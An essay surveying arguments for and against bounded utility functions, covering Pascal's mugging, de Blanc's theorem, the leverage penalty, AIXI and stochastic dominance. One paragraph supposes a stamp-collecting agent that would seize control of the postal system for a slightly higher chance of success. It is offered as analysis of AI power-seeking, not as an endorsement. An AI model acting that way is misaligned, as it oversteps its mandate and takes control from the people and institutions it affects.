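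A mugger could also exploit the agent's uncertainty about its own values. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that its true utility function is unbounded and averages over the possibilities, the unbounded one dominates the average. The agent can avoid this by rescaling each candidate function to lie between 0 and 1 before averaging, but then it never fully acts on the possibility that its values have no limit.

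### "The utility function is not up for grabs"

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in a January 2008 essay. "The utility function is not up for grabs," he wrote, meaning that decision theory should serve what people care about rather than change it. He said that he loved life without limit, and that no finite number of years N would make him prefer an 80.0001% chance of living N years to an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years. He concluded that his utility function was unbounded.

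An agent with bounded utility can still prefer an 80% chance of living forever to an 80.0001% chance of any finite life, for example if every finite life has a utility below 0.5 and living forever has a utility of 1. A version of the argument that compares only finite lives does rule out a bound. If for every lifespan there is a longer one that the agent would accept at 80% in place of 80.0001%, each such step must raise utility by at least the same small percentage, so utility has no upper limit. Yudkowsky endorsed something like this in the comments on *Trust in Bayes*. He wrote that an agent with a bound would at some point prefer a 50% chance of a decillion units of fun to a 49.99% chance of 3^^^3 units, which seemed to him "simply stupid".

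But one can make such an offer again and again. In a later post, *The Lifespan Dilemma*, Yudkowsky started with an 80% chance of living for 10^10,000,000,000 years and a 20% chance of dying within the hour. Each further offer lengthens the life immensely and makes surviving the hour slightly less likely, as in the devil's trades. Someone who accepts them all is almost certain to die within the hour. Yudkowsky thought this much worse than the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim in population ethics that enough lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller number of excellent ones. So his love of life without limit also conflicts with another of his preferences, and he has to give up at least one of them.

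Defenders of a bound add that most people's intuitions about huge numbers contradict each other, and someone with contradictory preferences has no utility function for a bound to distort. They also point out that utility, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, describes how an agent chooses between gambles. If you maximise expected utility and would refuse the mugger at some fixed probability however large the stake, your refusal implies a bound of roughly the utility you would lose by paying, divided by that probability. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't settle whether utility is bounded, but Leonard Savage's 1954 axioms, which cover a wider range of gambles, imply that it is.

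These replies are strong against someone who uses those axioms to justify maximising expected utility. Yudkowsky could still answer that he is more sure of wanting a longer life than of any axiom about infinite lotteries.

### Where to put the bound

*Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* argues from introspection for bounded utility. When its author tries to imagine a better and better utopia, each improvement adds less than the one before, whether it makes more people happy or one person happier. Someone who valued only the number of paperclips in the universe would not experience this, because each paperclip would add as much as the last. This may show what the author's values are like at scales a person can imagine, but it is weaker evidence about scales too large to imagine.

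A commenter asked how anyone would find the bound. A bound of practical size looks like a failure to care about large numbers of people, while one like 3^^^^3 makes no practical difference. The author replied that the bound lies well above any hopes for humanity's future with superintelligent AI, though not wildly above them. The same commenter described a kind of "utility death", in which someone who nears the bound cares less and less about each new thing.

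*Notes on Pascal's Mugging* describes an immortal agent that reaches its maximum utility after a million years, then stops moving and starves because every action has become equally worthless. This can happen with a hard cap, but not with a function like n/(n + 1,000), which never reaches its limit. An agent with that function always prefers more, although it accepts very little risk to get it.

A bound on total welfare also raises what philosophers call the Egyptology objection, because how close the world is to the bound depends on how well people lived in the distant past. Suppose the utility of n billion happy lives, past and future, is n/(n + 100), and an agent must choose between a safe policy that adds 10 billion happy lives for certain and a risky one that has a 38% chance of adding 30 billion. The safe policy has the higher expected utility if nobody has lived happily before, but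 the risky one does if 100 billion people have. The agent might then have to study ancient Egypt before it could choose, even though nothing it does affects the Egyptians.

The post *how do bounded utility functions work if you are uncertain* considers avoiding this problem by counting only the difference that an action makes. But its author worried that an agent doing this could be led through a series of trades back to where it began. A function such as 1 − 2^(−n/100) avoids the problem without that danger, because extra happy lives in the past reduce the possible gains from every option by the same factor. However, it has no lower bound if n can be negative, so it can't accommodate unlimited suffering.

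### Bounds in AIXI

AIXI's rewards are discounted, so their total is already finite and its designers never had to choose a bound on ethical grounds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each step counts for 1% less than the one before, the total can't exceed 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. A mugger who wants the agent to give up one full reward now can threaten at most the remaining 99 units, so the agent complies only if the threat has a probability above one in 99. This protection comes from giving little weight to the distant future, since a reward a thousand steps away counts for about 1/23,000 as much as one now.

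*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* allows continuous utility functions in place of rewards. These functions are bounded for a different reason: the set of possible histories is compact. In this setting, compactness means that if there are finitely many possibilities at each step, an endless series of choices always leads to a complete history.

A continuous utility function must be bounded if each step of a history has only finitely many possibilities. Suppose the function had no upper limit. Then at least one first step must have continuations with arbitrarily high utilities, as must at least one second step after it, and so on forever. Choosing such a step each time gives an infinite history in which, however much has already happened, the utility could still turn out to be arbitrarily high. But that history has some finite utility, and continuity requires that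 a long enough beginning fix the utility to within, say, one unit of that number. This is a contradiction, so the function must have an upper limit, and the same argument gives it a lower one.

For the good-days function, this method traces out the endless run of good days, where the function is discontinuous. Continuity also rules out Yudkowsky's endless offers to wait, which work like the button that is always better to press one step later.

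The argument depends on there being finitely many possible perceptions at each step. If the agent could perceive any whole number at a single step, a utility equal to the first number it saw would be continuous and unbounded. Continuity also excludes some bounded utilities, such as one that is 1 if humanity never dies out and 0 otherwise. That goal is simple, but no finite stretch of history can show that it has been achieved.

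An agent with bounded utility may still take drastic actions. If it wants only 100 stamps and has a 99.9% chance of buying them successfully, it would still seize control of the postal system if that raised the chance to 99.99%. But it has less reason than an unbounded collector to try a plan that is unlikely to succeed. A collector that values every stamp equally would give up 100 certain stamps for a 1% chance of a trillion, while the agent that wants only 100 would refuse. That restraint lasts only as long as its plans for taking control are less reliable than buying the stamps.

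## The case for keeping utility unbounded

If each happy life matters as much as the one before, value has no upper limit. Someone who believes this won't accept a bounded utility function just because it makes the sums converge. They hold that the utility function is "not up for grabs", as Yudkowsky put it, and that the problem must be elsewhere in the calculation.

De Blanc's theorem relies on several assumptions besides unbounded utility that could be questioned instead. It assumes a prior that gives every computable hypothesis a probability above some computable lower bound, a utility function whose size a program can check, and an agent that evaluates actions by summing probability times utility.

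### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested changing the prior. Few people can decide the fate of very many others, so an agent should assign a low prior probability to being one of them. Suppose that each person's fate depends on exactly one decision-maker. In a world of a trillion people, at most a thousand decision-makers can each control a billion fates. A random person therefore has at most a one in a billion chance of controlling a billion fates, and in general at most a 1/N chance of controlling N. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky called this a leverage penalty. He allowed for some shared responsibility and put the limit at 100/N.

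If a hypothesis gives the agent control over N lives, the penalty divides its probability by N, which cancels the size of the stakes. That isn't enough to make the sum converge, because infinitely many hypotheses could each contribute one expected life. Yudkowsky therefore kept the usual penalty for complexity as well. Leaving aside the factor of 100, a hypothesis with a k-bit program then contributes at most

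$$2^{-k} \times \frac{1}{N} \times N = 2^{-k}$$

expected lives, and these contributions have a finite sum. De Blanc's theorem doesn't apply, because no program can calculate a floor under probabilities that depend on how many people each hypothesis involves.

The cancellation works when utility depends on the number of people affected, but Bostrom's mugger offered Pascal extra days of his own life. Yudkowsky suggested counting points in a network of causes and effects instead of people. If Pascal's life will last N days, he meets the mugger on only one of them, so the chance of finding himself at that point is again about 1/N. An agent that could enjoy unlimited utility in a single moment would still be vulnerable to the mugging.

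### Evidence that can never be enough

A very small prior probability can make an agent immune to evidence. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger offers to save a googolplex ($10^{10^{100}}$) lives for five dollars. The passer-by refuses because the prior probability of having so much influence is about one in a googolplex. The stranger then tears a hole in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The passer-by still refuses, since overcoming such odds would take on the order of $10^{100}$ bits of evidence. Yudkowsky estimated that a century of human experience could supply odds of $10^{10^{26}}$ to 1 "at the absurdly most", far less than needed.

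A few days later, the passer-by, who is a physicist, hears from a colleague who has explained dark energy with simple equations that fit all the telescope data. The physicist rejects the equations because they also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people, whose existence depends on what happens on Earth now.

Yudkowsky pointed out that the penalty causes no such trouble at the scale of the known universe. If the future could hold 10^80 centuries of life and only about 10^11 humans live early enough to affect all of it, the prior probability of being one of them is about 10^−68. Overcoming that improbability takes only about 226 bits of evidence, and human eyes send the brain about a megabit per second. Looking around the room is enough to convince you that you are an early human, provided you take what you see at face value.

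The passer-by can respond to the hole in the sky without believing the stranger. If the hole is a billion times more likely to appear when the offer is genuine, the probability rises from 1/N to a billion/N, and the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion. The passer-by should pay whether the stranger promises a googolplex lives or 3^^^3, because only the strength of the evidence matters. With the complexity penalty, the evidence has to be stronger. If the stranger's story takes 100 bits to specify, the evidence must favor the offer by about 10^30 to 1 before the five dollars save one expected life.

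Yudkowsky found this line of reasoning "a bit suspicious", since the passer-by hands over the money while insisting that the offer is almost certainly a lie. He said he would instead decide his prior had been wrong, and listen. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't allow this, but he thought it reasonable for someone with limited computing power who sees something their calculations had practically ruled out. He would do it only for evidence he had actually seen, so a mugger couldn't exploit him by asking him to imagine a hole in the sky. This is a sensible reaction for a person, but an AI would need an exact rule, and Yudkowsky admitted he didn't have one.

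### Should stakes affect beliefs?

Alex Mennen argued in 2017 that the leverage penalty corrects the wrong part of the calculation. Yudkowsky had inferred that anyone who refuses to pay must give the offer a probability of about 1/3^^^3 or less. This follows only if 3^^^3 lives are worth 3^^^3 times as much as one, which Mennen thought was a poor description of what people want. His argument gives people whose concern levels off as the number of lives grows a good reason to reject the penalty, but it won't persuade someone who has thought about it and still values every life equally.

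Such a person also has reason to hesitate because probabilities are supposed to match the world. Yudkowsky had denied that events are less likely because they are terrible, and he added in the comments on *Pascal's Mugging* that physics doesn't forbid small events from having large effects, citing the first replicating molecule in the ancient seas. Hanson's penalty is compatible with both points because it depends on how rare a position is, not on how much is at stake. The first replicator affected everything that has lived since, but it was one molecule among an astronomical number that started nothing.

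A commenter on one of Christiano's 2022 posts suggested penalising the stakes directly, by lowering the probability of each hypothesis according to the gap between the best and worst expected utility that any policy could achieve if the hypothesis were true. For instance, one could divide a hypothesis's original weight w by 1 + R, where R is the gap. The hypothesis then adds at most wR/(1 + R), which is less than w, to the difference in expected utility between two policies. The weights have a finite sum, so the agent can always compare the policies. But the agent's beliefs now depend on its values, so two physicists with the same data could disagree about dark energy because only one of them cares about future people. Yudkowsky's point about physics seems decisive against this version.

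*What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends priors that penalize large utilities. Its author thinks that refusing Pascal's mugger is obviously rational and that, given results like Beckstead and Thomas's, the most promising justification is extreme confidence that the mugger is lying or mistaken. The author concedes that an agent with such a prior might still take some long shots.

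Christiano raised a different objection in the comments on *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the post with his proof about a lottery that is better than itself. A universe can contain 3^^^3 people without anyone having unusual influence. If they all face the same choice of sandwich and reason as you do, your way of choosing determines what all of them eat. None of these people is in a rare position, so the leverage penalty protects only an agent that counts what its own action causes and ignores the matching decisions of others.

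### Utility that no program can measure

A utility function can also fall outside the theorem by being uncomputable. In de Blanc's example, the utility of a sequence of perceptions equals its Kolmogorov complexity. Complexity has no upper limit, but no program can keep finding sequences of provably higher and higher complexity, because the program would itself be a short description of them. De Blanc's proof uses hypotheses that search for outcomes with a guaranteed high utility, and that search would fail here.

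De Blanc wrote that every policy then has a finite expected utility. Whether this is true depends on the prior. The example prior in his paper gives program number i a weight proportional to 2^−i. Writing down i takes about 2 log₂ i bits, so if a program can carry out the policy, the resulting sequence has a complexity of at most about 2 log₂ i plus a constant. The sum of 2^−i × (2 log₂ i + constant) converges quickly. But this prior is much steeper than Solomonoff's. There are about a billion 30-bit programs, so a typical one has a number around a billion and a weight of around 2^−1,000,000,000 in De Blanc's prior. The Solomonoff prior would give it 2^−30.

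With the Solomonoff prior, the expected utility is infinite. Consider a program that flips a coin until it lands heads and then outputs 2ⁿ random bits, where n is the number of flips, followed by an endless row of stop signs. This program doesn't have to measure complexity, because most random strings are incompressible. More than half of all strings of length l have a complexity of at least l − 1, since there aren't enough shorter programs to produce them. As in the St Petersburg proof, the Solomonoff prior keeps at least a fixed fraction c of each outcome's probability, so each n adds at least

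$$c \times \frac{1}{2^n} \times \frac12 \times (2^n - 1) \;\ge\; \frac{c}{4}$$

to the expected utility, and there are infinitely many values of n.

Summing over the strings by length gives the same result. The incompressible strings of length l have a total weight of at least a constant times 1/(l (log l)²) and a complexity of about l. The sum of weight times complexity is therefore at least a constant times the sum of 1/(log l)², which diverges.

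Few people would want this utility function, which ranks random static above any film. Commenters on *Pascal's Mugging* had suggested a milder rule, that utility should grow no faster than the complexity of a scenario. 3^^^^3 deaths take few bits to describe, so they would count for little more than a much smaller number of deaths, and the mugger's threat would lose its force. One commenter found this plausible because killing 3^^^^^3 puppies doesn't feel much worse than killing 3^^^^3. Yudkowsky awarded the remark a mock prize for scope insensitivity, the failure to care more about larger numbers. Under the proposal, each life no longer matters as much as the last. The rule also doesn't guarantee that expected utility converges, since utility equal to complexity satisfies it.

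In the same thread, the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed counting everyone but giving people different weights. He started from the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which a person has many future selves, and argued that you should weight each self by its measure, roughly its share of reality. He extended this to other people by giving a person less weight the more bits it takes to describe their universe and locate them in it. Locating one person among 1,024 takes about ten bits, so each gets about 1/1,024 of their universe's weight. The weights of all the people in a universe therefore add up to no more than its prior probability.

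Like the leverage penalty, Dai's proposal divides by the number of people, but it adjusts the agent's values rather than its beliefs. The physicist can accept the equations about dark energy and care less about each of the googolplex people. However, the weights of all possible people add up to at most 1, so total utility is bounded if there is a limit to how good a single life can be. A commenter asked whether adding a very happy person to a universe of 100 super happy people would make things worse, since the newcomer would take a little weight from each of the others.

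### Leaving out the divergent lotteries

De Blanc suggested that perhaps an agent shouldn't consider every computable environment. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, developed a related idea in the comments on Christiano's post. He was comfortable with unbounded utility as long as extreme outcomes are so improbable that expected utility stays finite.

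Garrabrant's proposal relies on the difference between finite and infinite mixtures. A mixture is a lottery whose prizes are other lotteries. If you mix finitely many lotteries with finite expected utilities, the mixture's expected utility is finite too. It stays finite when the agent learns something to which it gave a probability above zero, because updating at most divides the sum by that probability. But the expected utility of an infinite mixture can diverge. A guaranteed prize of 2ⁿ units has a finite value for every n, but if you mix these prizes with probabilities of 1/2ⁿ, you get the St Petersburg game. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require an agent to rank only finite mixtures. Christiano's lottery is an infinite mixture, so an agent that follows Garrabrant's rule can leave it unranked.

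Nate Soares, who directed the same institute, also refused to take infinite mixtures for granted. Christiano replied that his own beliefs about the number of happy people already resemble a St Petersburg game. He gave at least a 5% chance that a civilisation could last extraordinarily long by using almost no energy, which might mean 10^100 times as many happy lives as he would otherwise expect. The universe might also be vastly larger than the part we can reach, or include every possible set of physical constants. Each such possibility increases the population by a far larger factor than it reduces the probability. He thought some universes with 3^^^3 people were only about 2^1000 times less likely than our own, and he had never heard anyone seriously argue that we should be certain the world isn't that big.

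Soares answered that we can't affect the distant parts of a vast universe, and that computing errors accumulate even in a civilisation that uses hardly any energy. He also suspected that philosophers were wrong to treat whole universes as outcomes. Coming home from the shop with or without milk works as an outcome, but that doesn't show that one can assign utilities and probabilities to entire mathematical universes. He said that Christiano's argument had shifted his view a little, and he kept bounded utility on his list of possible answers.

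Christiano also doubted that it would help to show that divergent lotteries never occur. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, discovering that B is impossible removes the practical problem, but you have still learned that your preferences were unreliable. This is a good reply to anyone who excludes divergent lotteries only because they cause trouble. Soares hoped for an independent reason to think that such lotteries make no sense, but he didn't claim to have one.

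A stricter rule would allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so that every expected utility is finite. But an agent that follows this rule gives zero probability to every outcome outside a finite list, and evidence can't raise a probability from zero. The agent could extend the list whenever it thought of a new outcome, but its preferences might then change with each addition, just as the agent with the good-days table switches between tea and coffee as it adds rows.

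Both rules are incompatible with the Solomonoff prior, which includes a St Petersburg game for every unbounded computable utility function. They also don't prevent recklessness, since an agent whose expected utilities are all finite may still give up a guaranteed good outcome for a one in 10^30 chance of an enormously better one.

### Other ways to choose

The agent could instead keep its probabilities and utilities but ignore some small probabilities when making decisions, as Kaj Sotala proposed in his 2015 post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*. He reasoned that expected utility is a good guide when you take similar gambles often enough for luck to average out. He suggested ignoring any event you would expect to happen less than once in your lifetime, though he acknowledged that the exact threshold was somewhat arbitrary. Taken literally, the rule implies that most people shouldn't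 insure their homes against fire.

If an agent ignores every hypothesis with a probability below one in a million, at most a million hypotheses remain, so its expected utility is a finite sum. But the result depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. A one in a thousand risk of death might consist of 2,000 different accidents, each with a probability of one in two million, and an agent that considered them separately would ignore them all.

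*Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* points out that a threshold can also reverse an agent's preferences when lotteries are mixed. Suppose the agent prefers a 1.5 in a million chance of saving ten million lives to saving one life for certain. Now suppose it gets the option it chooses only if a fair coin lands heads. The chance of saving ten million lives falls to 0.75 in a million, which is below the threshold, so the agent ignores it and prefers a 50% chance of saving one life, even though the coin halves both probabilities.

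A commenter on the same post recommended *stochastic dominance*, citing work by the philosopher Christian Tarsney. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of utility, and a better chance of reaching some level. An agent that merely avoids dominated options never has to sum an infinite series. It can still tell that a St Petersburg game with one extra unit on every prize is better than the ordinary game. It also won't conclude that Christiano's lottery is better than itself, because swapping the prizes for coin flips leaves every probability the same.

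The rule doesn't settle many choices by itself. The slow train gives the traveller a better chance of reaching a utility of 6, and the fast train gives a better chance of reaching 10, so neither dominates. Tarsney argued that the rule becomes much more demanding if the agent is also uncertain about how much value exists in the rest of the universe.

Suppose an agent cares about the total number of happy lives and, because it is uncertain about the rest of the universe, spreads its probability for that total fairly evenly over a range of a billion. Saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching any given total in that range by about one in a billion. A 1% chance of saving a thousand lives raises it by about ten in a billion, so the gamble dominates as long as more extreme totals don't become improbable too quickly. But a one in a trillion chance of saving 3^^^3 lives can't raise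 the chance of reaching any total by more than one in a trillion. Saving one life for certain raises the chance of reaching totals in the middle of the range by more than that, so the agent may turn down the gamble.

The agent may also accept the gamble, since it gives a better chance of reaching totals far above the range. Under Tarsney's argument, people may therefore refuse a mugger but aren't required to. The probability at which refusal becomes permissible also depends on lives that the agent can't affect, much as in the Egyptology objection to bounded utility. And if the agent's prior includes every computable hypothesis, even walking off a cliff might offer the best chance of reaching some enormous total, which is enough to prevent any other action from dominating it.
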